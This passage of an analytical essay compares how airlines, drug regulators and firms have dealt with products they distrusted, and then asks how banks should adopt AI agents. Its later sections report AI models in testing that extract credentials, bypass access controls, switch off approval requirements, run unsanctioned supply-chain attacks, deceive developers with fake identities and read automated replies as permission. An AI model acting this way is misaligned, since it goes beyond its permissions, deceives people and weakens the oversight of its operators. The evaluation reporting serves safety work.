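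Boeing said that the MAX used 14 percent less fuel than its most efficient older 737s, so going without new aircraft was expensive too. Suppose a MAX would save an airline $2 million a year, and an Airbus would save the same but arrive five years later. Choosing Airbus would cost the airline $10 million per aircraft in lost savings, or $500 million for a fleet of 50, before any retraining. If a crash would cost the airline $1 billion that its insurance didn't cover, and the airline cared only about its average profits, it would switch to Airbus only if flying the MAX raised the airline's chance of a crash by more than 50 percentage points.

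No decent board would accept a risk like that, because the calculation leaves out the passengers' lives. But it shows that an airline's financial interest alone would do little to protect passengers, even when the airline is an expert and a crash would cost it a great deal of money.

### How certification changes the decision

When regulators ground a dangerous aircraft, airlines cannot keep flying it while they wait for a safer one. They also have less reason to want to, because competitors with the same aircraft have to stop too, although they can still lose passengers to airlines that fly something else. In June 2019 an airline could order, keep or cancel a MAX, but could not fly passengers in it. IAG could therefore place its order early and let the regulators decide whether the aircraft was safe.

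Certification can take a long time. IAG's letter of intent included the MAX 10, the largest version of the MAX. The FAA did not certify it until October 2026, according to CAPA's *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026* (2026). The first deliveries should come in 2027, eight years after the letter. Until the FAA certified the MAX 10, no airline could gain an advantage by flying it.

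The arrangement depends on the regulator being right. The FAA certified the MAX with faulty software and left it in service after the first crash. Britain let the Comet fly again after a crash before anyone had found the cause. Airlines that rely on an official certificate may also check less carefully for faults themselves, although BOAC voluntarily grounded its Comets after a crash, and Ethiopian Airlines did the same with its MAXs.

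A bank buying an AI agent is in some ways like an airline buying aircraft. It has only a few suppliers to choose from, switching is expensive, and a seller worried about losing it may offer a discount.

Unlike an aircraft, a bank's AI agent needs no certificate that an authority could suspend. Yann LeCun's comparison of AI with jet engines omits this difference. Jets became very safe under regulators who could ground them. OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra affected its customers much as a grounding affects airlines, but OpenAI made that decision itself and could have decided otherwise.

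On the other hand, a bank doesn't have to wait years for a rival's product, so it has less excuse than an airline for staying with a supplier it distrusts. But it may have more trouble knowing when to leave. An airliner crash makes the news within hours, and investigators usually publish the cause and the exact model. An AI agent can pay the wrong vendor without anyone noticing, and other banks may never hear about it.

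## Medicines and vaccines: approval, withdrawal and waiting

A medicine, like an aircraft, needs a government's approval before anyone can sell it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives that approval. Until it does, even a hospital willing to accept the risk of a new drug has to wait. Its competitors have to wait too, so no hospital loses business to a bolder one. Waiting mainly harms the patients the drug would have helped.

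### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe deformities in roughly 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. The FDA kept it off the American market at the time because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked the company for better evidence. But the company had already given thalidomide to American doctors to try on patients, a practice the law hardly regulated.

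The scandal helped Congress pass a law that Senator Estes Kefauver had wanted for another reason. Peltzman (1973) writes in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that Kefauver's hearings were largely about companies charging high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. Before 1962 the FDA had at most 180 days to stop a drug that its maker had not shown to be safe. The new law removed the time limit, so a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. It also required companies to prove that a drug worked and gave the FDA control over trials on people.

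Sam Peltzman, an economist, argued that the law harmed patients more than it helped them. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To test whether the number would have fallen anyway, he built a model from the figures for 1948 to 1962, using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. He estimated that patients lost far more from missing useful drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

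That paper did not cover safety. The argument that delay causes deaths comes from the larger study on which Peltzman based the paper. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in a magazine sympathetic to his views, gives his estimate that sickness and death from withheld drugs cost $300 million to $400 million a year.

Suppose ten new drugs are ready for sale. Nine would each save 1,000 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 5,000 people before anyone noticed. Two more years of testing would identify the bad drug, but 18,000 people would die waiting for the other nine. If three months of testing were enough, 2,250 people would die waiting and 5,000 would be saved. So whether testing is worthwhile depends on how long it takes and how many lives the delayed drugs would save. Regulators may test for too long because the public can see the victims of a bad drug, while the people who die waiting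 for a good one seldom know that it would have saved them.

Peltzman's work had an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policymakers, according to a 1977 essay in the magazine Regulation. The essay points out that nobody knows a drug's risks and benefits precisely, and that people may value them differently. His model also used only 15 years of data, during which the number of new drugs varied widely. The number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Companies might have run out of easy discoveries, or thalidomide might have made them more careful even without a new law. Peltzman replied, fairly convincingly, that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961 but about half as many from 1966 to 1971, although British companies had access to the same science.

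Peltzman's estimate that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year deserves little confidence, because he judged which drugs worked largely by how they fared in the market. He checked the results against experts' ratings, but doctors can prescribe a useless drug for years. When the FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products it had approved before 1962, it found about 1,050 of them ineffective, many of which had been selling well. Peltzman was probably still right that delay has victims whom regulators tend to overlook.

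### RotaShield in the United States

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, and nearly every child in the world catches it. In the 1990s it killed 20 to 40 American children a year and put at least 50,000 in hospital. The FDA licensed the first vaccine against it, Wyeth's RotaShield, on 31 August 1998, and official advisers recommended it for every American infant. Glass (2006) reports in *New Hope for Defeating Rotavirus* that over 600,000 children received it in nine months.

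By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception, in which part of the intestine slides into the next part and blocks it. Doctors can usually reverse this with an enema or surgery, but an untreated infant may die. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) called for an immediate halt to vaccination, and Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October.

The CDC first estimated the risk of intussusception at one case per 2,500 vaccinated infants. About a year later, according to MIT Technology Review, the best estimate was one in 10,000. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* gives a range of one in 5,000 to one in 12,000. Roger Glass, who led the CDC's work on such viruses, reported that the risk might be as low as one in 30,000 if doctors gave the vaccine only to very young babies. That figure is less certain, because intussusception naturally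 becomes more common between two and six months of age. *Epidemiology of intussusception in sub-Saharan Africa* suggests that this explains at least part of the apparent difference in risk between younger and older babies.

About 4 million babies are born in the United States each year. If the vaccine prevented 80 percent of severe cases, vaccinating them all would save 16 to 32 lives a year and keep at least 40,000 children out of hospital. At the CDC's first estimate, it would also cause 1,600 cases of intussusception a year. If one in 100 of those infants died, there would be 16 deaths, equal to the lower figure for lives saved. At the later estimate, there would be 400 cases, and one in 25 would have to die to reach the same number of deaths.

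American hospitals save nearly all such infants, so RotaShield probably prevented more deaths than it caused even in the United States. But few lives were at stake, and the first estimate made the numbers of deaths prevented and caused look much closer than they were. In VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*, the CDC's Umesh Parashar says the United States considered even a risk of between one in 4,500 and one in 9,500 unacceptable.

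### The countries that did not adopt it

Rotavirus was far deadlier in poorer countries, where many children could not get to a hospital in time. Estimates of annual deaths worldwide before vaccination range from 352,000 (the lower figure in *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*) to 800,000 (the upper figure in an earlier MIT Technology Review article). Nearly all of these deaths were in poorer countries, but none of those countries adopted RotaShield.

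The table compares the deaths that the vaccine might have prevented and caused among a million infants. The first column uses the lowest estimate of rotavirus deaths and the CDC's first estimate of the risk, and assumes that the vaccine would prevent only 30 percent of those deaths. The middle column uses the later estimate of the risk and the figure of about 500,000 deaths a year from *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011). It also assumes 60 percent protection, close to the result of a later African trial described in BioCentury's *RotaShield*. The last column uses Glass's estimate that rotavirus killed one child in 200 in the developing world, and the American rate of protection. The table assumes that every case of intussusception was fatal, which certainly overstates the harm, because there are no good figures for how many infants survived it in these countries.

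| Per million infants | Least favourable | Middle | Most favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without a vaccine | 2,700 | 3,800 | 5,000 |
| Share prevented | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Deaths prevented | 810 | 2,300 | 4,000 |
| Intussusception cases, all assumed fatal | 400 | 100 | 83 |

Even in the first column, the vaccine saves two lives for each death it causes, and in the middle column it saves 23. Glass suggested that it might save 150 lives for each case of intussusception, which is too optimistic. He seems to have combined the risk of one in 30,000 with one rotavirus death per 200 children, which would be right only if the vaccine prevented every rotavirus death.

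In February 2000 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the CDC discussed the vaccine's future with policymakers from developing countries. WHO's *Report on the meeting on future directions for rotavirus vaccine research* covered the ethics of using the vaccine, the industry's views and what researchers knew about intussusception. According to Glass, a senior Indian official said he knew the vaccine would save 100,000 children in his country, but that after the first case of intussusception he "would not be forgiven" for allowing a vaccine the United States had withdrawn. Rotavirus killed an estimated 146,000 Indian children in 2003, so his figure was plausible if the vaccine worked well there.

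This official was cautious mostly because he feared blame. Nobody would hold him responsible for deaths from an old disease if he refused the vaccine, but his critics could point to each injured child if he accepted it. A bank manager could reason the same way about an AI agent, since a wrong payment by the agent is easier to blame on the manager than a year of slow work by clerks. Charles Weijer, a bioethicist, called it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard of acceptable risk to poorer countries, but this official applied it to his own country because he expected voters and newspapers to do the same.

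There were better reasons to hesitate too. Nobody had shown that RotaShield worked in malnourished children, and an earlier vaccine that cut severe illness by 88 percent in Finland had given disappointing results in Africa and Peru. RotaShield was also expensive. At $38 a dose, giving 1,000 children three doses each would have cost $114,000. By the table's middle column, that would have prevented about 2.3 deaths, at roughly $50,000 each, far more than most poor countries could spend. Wyeth might have offered them a lower price, but it soon stopped making the vaccine, so even countries that wanted it could no longer buy it.

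### Seven years for a safer vaccine

Two safer vaccines, Merck's RotaTeq and GlaxoSmithKline's Rotarix, arrived in 2006. According to *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story*, each went through a trial of more than 60,000 infants and prevented 85 to 95 percent of severe cases. Later monitoring in several countries found that these vaccines also carried a small risk of intussusception. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* estimates the risk at about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants, compared with about ten for RotaShield.

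The WHO did not recommend rotavirus vaccines for every country until 2009, because the first large trials had been in richer ones. If RotaShield had prevented only a tenth of the world's rotavirus deaths in the seven years before 2006, it would have saved about 250,000 children, on the lowest estimate of deaths. In the United States, on the figures above, seven years without a vaccine led to far fewer deaths, between 112 and 224, but also to at least 280,000 hospital stays.

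Some of the delay came from the large trials that RotaShield's failure had made necessary. Using RotaShield in the meantime might have slowed those trials, because researchers can't easily justify giving infants a placebo when a vaccine is available. But many poor countries had no rotavirus vaccine for a decade, so the gain from waiting would have had to be enormous to justify it.

Schwartz (2012), in *The First Rotavirus Vaccine and the Politics of Acceptable Risk*, notes that people regularly cite RotaShield as evidence that American vaccine monitoring works. The monitoring did find a rare side effect within a year, but the children who might have gained most from the vaccine lived in countries that had never used it.

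### Pausing the AstraZeneca vaccine

In March 2021 several European countries paused use of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots, often with bleeding and low platelet counts. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) found that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks, and most of the countries soon resumed using it. Denmark, which had paused on 11 March, dropped the vaccine in April.

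Søren Brostrøm, who led the Danish Health Authority, broadly agreed with the EMA. In the authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* (2021), he explained that Denmark had the epidemic under control, had other vaccines, and had already vaccinated many of its oldest people. The people next in line were younger and less likely to become severely ill. He added that he would not hesitate to use the vaccine if Denmark had a severe outbreak and its hospitals were under pressure.

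Suppose a vaccine kills five in every million people who take it, and infection kills one person in every two million each week. Someone who refuses the vaccine and waits three weeks for a different one has a 1.5 in a million risk of dying in that time, so waiting is safer. If infection is ten times as common, or the wait is 30 weeks, that risk is 15 in a million and taking the first vaccine is safer. These figures assume that either vaccine gives full protection at once, and they ignore the people an unvaccinated person might infect. But they show how equally cautious officials in two countries could make opposite choices about the same vaccine.

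Denmark estimated the effects of waiting before it decided. In a memo of 25 March, its health authority, Sundhedsstyrelsen (2021), predicted that 35 to 175 people with COVID-19 would die between 11 March and 15 April. It did not calculate how many of them the AstraZeneca vaccine would have saved, but thought the number was small, partly because Denmark had not planned to give that vaccine to the elderly. It estimated that dropping the vaccine altogether would delay the national vaccination programme by two or three weeks and might keep some restrictions in place three weeks longer.

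The authority also considered giving the vaccine only to older people, as other countries had done, because they were in more danger from the virus and most of the reported clots had been in younger people. But Denmark had already vaccinated so many of its oldest people that this would not have sped up the programme much. The authority also expected many people to refuse the vaccine after the pause. In one of its scenarios, the number of people accepting an invitation fell to 40 percent of its earlier level. A buyer that pauses its use of a product may therefore find the product less useful when it resumes.

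*Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19* (Faranda, Alberti and colleagues, 2021) estimates how many extra deaths the pauses would cause in France and Italy. It uses a standard epidemic model, in which people move from susceptible to infected to immune. In the model, a seven-day pause led to about 160 extra deaths in France and 790 in Italy, where the virus was spreading faster. A 14-day pause led to about 430 and 1,700. The paper estimates that clots would kill at most 0.6 people a day in each country if vaccination continued, so a week's pause would prevent at most about four deaths from clots in each.

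These estimates are probably much too high. Faranda and colleagues call them rough, and they assume that a country without AstraZeneca's vaccine gives no vaccine at all, but France and Italy also had vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna. PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* reviews 12 later studies of the pauses. One of them, by Vageesh Jain and Paula Lorgelly, compared nine European countries that paused with 19 that didn't. In the weeks after the pause, vaccination was less than 1 percent lower in the first group, a difference that could have been chance. Jain and Lorgelly could not fully account for late deliveries, but their result suggests that the pauses caused far fewer deaths in Europe than the model implied.

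South Africa had much less choice. In February 2021 it decided not to use the AstraZeneca vaccine because it worried that the vaccine would not protect people against the local variant of the virus, and it gave health workers Johnson & Johnson's vaccine instead. In April the United States paused that vaccine over similar clots, and South Africa did the same. The United States could continue with other vaccines, but South Africa's whole programme stopped for two weeks as a new wave of infections was beginning.

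South Africa's pause resembles the rejection of RotaShield, since in both cases a country followed an American decision although it had more to lose from waiting than the United States did. But South Africa's mistake, if it was one, lasted two weeks instead of several years. Denmark dropped Johnson & Johnson's vaccine as well, for much the same reasons as before.

### Makers that would not sell without indemnity

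Sometimes the cautious party is the seller. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new swine flu, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Insurers refused to cover the companies making the vaccine, and the companies refused to supply it without protection from lawsuits. In August Congress protected them by having injured people sue the government instead, much as the Price-Anderson Act had protected reactor makers. The government could still recover money from a negligent company.

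A maker could refuse to sell even a vaccine it thought very safe. Suppose it earned 10 cents on each of 40 million doses, or $4 million. If the vaccine paralysed one person in 100,000 and each of those 400 people won $200,000 in damages, the maker would owe $80 million. A government also values the lives the vaccine saves, which don't appear in the maker's accounts.

The risk turned out to be about that size. Doctors vaccinated more than 40 million people in the autumn of 1976 before reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, ended the programme in December. The expected epidemic never came. Some scientists had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, which would have let the government wait without losing much time.

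In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several American makers out of the market and raised prices. A 1986 law created a fund for children injured by vaccines. Families have to apply to the fund before they can sue a maker, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless to get money from it. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. At first, the tax depended partly on how many injuries a vaccine was likely to cause, and was $4.56 for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough but 29 cents for polio vaccine. Since 1997 it has been 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, so a maker doesn't pay less for selling a safer version. In 2011 the Supreme Court also ruled that the 1986 law prevents families from suing a maker for failing to use a safer design.

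Vaccine makers again made indemnity a condition of supply during the COVID-19 pandemic. American law already let the government protect them from nearly all lawsuits in an emergency. European governments agreed to cover some of their liabilities, and South Africa set up a fund for injured people in April 2021 after suppliers demanded one. India resisted Pfizer's request for similar protection and never bought the company's vaccine. But India made large quantities of other vaccines, so refusing did it less harm than it would have done South Africa.

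When a buyer indemnifies the seller, the seller is less careful and the buyer has more reason for caution. A government that buys a vaccine for its citizens and pays for the injuries bears much of the harm if the vaccine is dangerous and much of the loss if it waits, and Denmark weighed both.

### What a trial tells the buyer

The rotavirus trials had to be so large because the danger was rare. If a vaccine harms one infant in 10,000, a trial that vaccinates 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of including no such case (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). If it vaccinates 30,000, the chance falls to 5 percent. Pink Sheet's *Rotavirus Vaccine Phase III Trials May Require 60,000* reported the statistician Thomas Fleming's advice that trials might need 60,000 to 100,000 infants, about half of them on placebo.

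The placebo group matters because some infants develop intussusception without any vaccine. In RotaShield's trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed it, against one of about 4,600 who received a placebo. The difference hinted at a danger but could easily have been due to chance. The trials behind the 1998 licence therefore could not rule out a risk of one in 2,500, and only wider use showed that the risk was real.

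A drug trial assigns people at random to receive the drug or not, so any large difference between the groups probably comes from the drug. The maker must then sell the same product it tested, and the regulator can examine the results and refuse approval. Once the drug is on sale, doctors report injuries, and health authorities know roughly how many doses patients have received. A buyer of AI agents usually has nothing comparable. The public list of AI agent incidents doesn't show how many agents were running without trouble, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from it.

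A bank could produce some of this evidence more cheaply than a drug company can. It could randomly assign 60,000 old invoices to its clerks or to an agent that can't make payments, and compare their mistakes within days. But the invoices might not include the unusual situation in which the agent exceeds its permissions. An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test, a problem that doesn't arise when testing whether a vaccine harms infants' intestines. And the bank would have to repeat the trial whenever the developer changed the model.

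## What firms have done with AI they distrust

No authority had to approve ChatGPT for use at work, so employers decided for themselves whether to allow it. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and several large companies restricted it within months. Amazon warned its staff in January 2023 not to give chatbots confidential information. By May, Apple had restricted ChatGPT too, and JPMorgan and Bank of America had reportedly banned it, according to Fortune (2023). These companies were mainly worried about their secrets, because whatever an employee typed went to OpenAI, which could use it to train later models.

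### Samsung's three-year ban

Samsung Electronics at first let engineers in its chip division use ChatGPT. In April 2023 the division found three cases in which they had uploaded sensitive information, according to *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023). *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reports that one employee had pasted in confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another had shared a whole meeting to get minutes of it. Samsung worried that it could not easily retrieve or delete data on another company's servers, and that other people might see the data. In an internal survey that month, 65 percent of respondents said AI tools posed security dangers, according to *Samsung bans use of generative AI tools* (Tech Newsday, 2023).

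At the end of April, Samsung banned ChatGPT and other AI tools in the division that makes its phones and appliances (Kim, 2023, *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*). The chip division, where the leaks had happened, did not ban them entirely (KED Global), though Samsung limited how much text employees could enter into ChatGPT.

Samsung called the ban temporary, but it officially lasted until 12 June 2026, a little over three years. SamMobile reports that Samsung companies had relaxed some limits before then. During the ban, employees mostly used Gauss, Samsung's own AI system. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026) reports that the phone and appliance division then allowed all three outside services and kept Gauss, which works with the company's internal systems. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics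 brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea would get ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A safer version of ChatGPT had been available for most of that time. In the week before the ban, OpenAI said that users would be able to keep their conversations out of training, and that it would exclude business customers' conversations automatically. It launched a version for companies, ChatGPT Enterprise, in August 2023. If training had been Samsung's only objection, it could have returned to ChatGPT within about four months. But its data would still have been on another company's servers, and having Gauss made it easier to wait.

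In June 2026, Samsung said it wanted employees to have the best tools, and its chairman had recently called for faster adoption. It did not say that the outside services had become safe enough. Samsung also sells memory chips to OpenAI, so it had a commercial reason to be a good customer. The disadvantage of waiting had probably grown while the risk of a leak had fallen, and Samsung's statements don't show which mattered more.

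JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT in February 2023. About a year and a half later, it introduced LLM Suite, an internal service that gave employees access to OpenAI's models under the bank's controls. The bank had therefore objected to where its data would go, not to the model.

These bans are fairly good evidence that firms will hold back when they would bear the harm themselves, and that developers will then offer better terms. But developers could fix the problem with a contract and some changes to data storage, without changing the model. A promise not to train on a bank's data would not stop an agent from exceeding its permissions.

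### What a buyer can find out

An employer could understand the danger of a leak without knowing how ChatGPT worked. Finding out whether an agent will stay within its permissions is much harder, and most of the evidence comes from the company selling the agent.

Developers publish their main test results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out with the model on 3 September, and OpenAI revised it six days later. The revision clarified which tests OpenAI had built after training the model, and how one test, which tempts the model to misbehave, related to that training and to the break-in at Hugging Face. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and badly elsewhere. OpenAI added that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A bank that read the original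 card and signed a contract before the revision would have missed these warnings.

The new model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own simulation of internal coding work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks for Astra, and 73 flags for Sol. That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra and, if Sol did the same number of tasks, one per 740 for Sol. A bank that gave Astra 200 similar tasks a day could expect a flag about every eight working days.

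Some of the flagged behaviour would alarm a bank. In one case Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another it got around an application's access controls and created users directly in a database. It also allowed an automated task every available action and turned off the approval requirement before setting the task up. Astra drew fewer flags than Sol overall but searched for credentials more often.

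The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and reported less reassuring results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI asked each model it tested to complete a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. In the simulations, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which involve tampering with software that other people will install. It invented fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

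GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the still older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The older models never asked for permission. When AISI rewrote the instructions to specify exactly what was in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked something outside that scope.

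These percentages don't estimate what would happen in a bank. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, and other AI models simulated every system and person that Astra dealt with. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI based the exercise on earlier incidents, so it was testing situations where trouble was likely.

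OpenAI and AISI ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders, but both could be right. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, while AISI tested a single kind of serious misconduct. AISI's main figure also counts completed attacks, so it partly measures skill. For example, if Sol attempted an attack in 25 percent of runs and succeeded in 25 percent of those, it would complete attacks in about 6.3 percent of runs. If Astra attempted one in 32 percent of runs and succeeded in 90 percent of those, it would complete attacks in about 29 percent, despite attempting them only slightly more often. AISI did find more unsanctioned activity of various kinds from Astra, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

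A bank cares about both how often an agent misbehaves and how much damage it does. If the rates from OpenAI's simulation held in the bank, Sol would have 2.1 times as many serious lapses as Astra (73 ÷ 34). Astra would be the safer choice unless its average lapse did more than 2.1 times as much damage as Sol's. That is possible because Astra is so much better at attacking other systems, but neither set of tests measured the damage per lapse.

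The safest available choice may therefore be an older model. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in AISI's simulations, and a bank that already uses it avoids the cost of switching. But an older model is usually worse at the work, and newer models are not always more dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

Changing supplier might not solve the problem either, since OpenAI's main rivals have had similar incidents. AISI also had an incident when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers disabled. One run could produce several actions, so these counts don't measure how likely each model is to misbehave, but they give a bank no reason to think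 it would be safer with Anthropic.

A buyer also needs to know what other people could do with a new model. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a test in which models tried to break into a fictional research company's simulated network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on.

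Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", including those that buy no AI. A cautious bank therefore has reason both to keep a model it distrusts away from important systems and to use that model to find the bank's weaknesses before an attacker does.

New laws in Illinois and California require audits, which could give buyers evidence that doesn't come from the seller. But an auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own safety rules won't tell a bank how often an agent exceeds its permissions. An annual audit would also miss some versions. The bank would learn more if each version were tested with the safeguard settings customers use and the failure rates were published.

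### When buyers can't see quality

If buyers can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one, the safe one may disappear from the market. The economist George Akerlof explained why in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. A seller knows whether a car is good, but a buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. The average quality of the cars still for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and in the extreme case only bad cars remain.

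In an earlier example, a dangerous agent earned the bank an average of $4 million a year and a safer one $9.4 million. Suppose it costs a developer $3 million a year to supply the dangerous agent and $7.5 million to supply the safe one. If half the agents on sale are safe and the bank can't tell which, it will pay at most $6.7 million. That doesn't cover the safe developer's costs, so it leaves the market. The bank is left with a dangerous agent, though it would have paid $8 million for a safe one it could recognise. The safe developer would stay only if at least 65 percent of the agents on sale were safe.

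Guarantees are one remedy Akerlof discusses. Suppose every developer has to pay for its agent's accidents, which cost $60 million each. The dangerous agent, with a 10 percent yearly chance of an accident, now costs its developer $9 million to supply. The safe one, with a 1 percent chance, costs $8.1 million. The safe agent's developer can undercut its rival even if the bank knows nothing about either agent. This is another argument against contracts that leave the buyer with nearly all the loss.

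Unlike the sellers in Akerlof's model, AI developers don't fully know what they are selling. OpenAI, for example, revised its account of Astra within a week. A developer that doesn't know its agent is safe has no reason to withdraw it from a market where buyers underpay for safety. But it has little reason to spend money on safety that it can't prove to customers, so safe agents may still be scarce, much as good used cars are in Akerlof's model.

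Buyers also notice some flaws sooner than others. They notice within a day that an agent gives up too easily, but might use one for months before noticing that it had exceeded its permissions, so persistence helps sales more reliably than restraint does. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models but did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described this as a trade-off, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI acted against the sales incentive by withholding the model, though it was also facing lawsuits and a great deal of bad publicity.

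### How American banks responded in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face did not harm any bank, but Crosman (2026), in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, quickly called it a warning to banks that were deploying agents. Four months later, on 23 November, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) gave the most detailed account so far of what banks had done about it.

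Several large and medium-sized banks set up teams to study how the models escaped, whether their own systems had similar weaknesses and what protections to add. They then tightened the limits on their own agents. All the major US banks kept using agents, including in payments and wealth management.

Reuters' sources in banking and industry were unnamed, and some of the claims rest on just one of them:

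| What banks did, according to Reuters | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Limited which systems their agents can reach | 4 |
| Reviewed "kill switches" that disconnect an agent, and studied how to detect one using an employee's credentials | 4 |
| Tested, strengthened or extended access controls they already had | 3 |
| Restricted agents' credentials and authorised activities | 2 |
| Limited how long agents can keep working, and kept passwords and records out of their reach | 1 |
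| Limited how much work an agent can do | 1 |
| Tested backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | 1 |
| Became warier of adopting the newest models | 1 |

One source said the incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models, and linked this to the tighter limits on agents. This is the only evidence in the report that banks may have waited. It could mean that banks postponed buying new models, or that they bought them and gave them less access. Reuters doesn't name any bank that postponed adopting a model, or any model affected.

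The sources may also have had reasons to stress the banks' caution. Bankers would like regulators and customers to know that their bank has responded, and people in the security industry may want to sell the controls. But several sources described similar measures, and the measures are specific and sensible, so many banks probably restricted their agents and some may have delayed new ones. There is no sign that a major bank gave up agents.

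The limit on running time may help prevent long cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into AISI's simulated network, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. An agent that must stop every two hours would be very unlikely to finish such an attack unless it could save its progress and continue later. The limit would not prevent a wrong payment, which takes seconds.

A bank with a backup process for handling loans can switch off its AI agent and keep lending. The backup also makes it easier to replace the agent when a safer one appears.

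The banks were also keeping logs of what each agent did and whether a person had approved it, and storing them where the agent couldn't alter them. Naresh Raheja, a risk consultant who used to work for a US bank regulator, told Reuters that deployed agents can behave in ways nobody saw during testing. If so, a bank may eventually learn more about its agent from these logs than from a system card. A bank's logs would help other banks only if it shared them.

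Banks have been much stricter with agents that belong to someone else, such as one a customer might use to log in to an account and pay bills. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or completely blocked such agents. The banks say it is hard to tell whether a customer authorised what an agent is doing. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said it was "just too risky" to let in any outside agent, according to the Hindustan Times's version of the Reuters article.

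The same banks therefore restrict their own agents but refuse their customers' agents. They can limit what their own agents are permitted to do, and they keep the money those agents save. A customer's agent mostly benefits the customer, while the bank may have to deal with any fraud. The banks may also be protecting their deposits, since a customer's agent could move savings to a bank that pays more interest.

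Controls like these can slow adoption even when nobody decides to wait. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security specialists, told Daly that a company should reassess its controls whenever it updates a model, connects a new tool or gives an agent a broader mandate. He would scale the review to the risk. If a thorough review takes a bank six weeks and a new version appears every eleven, the bank is a version behind more than half the time. It may reasonably decide to skip some versions.

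### The outages of November 2026

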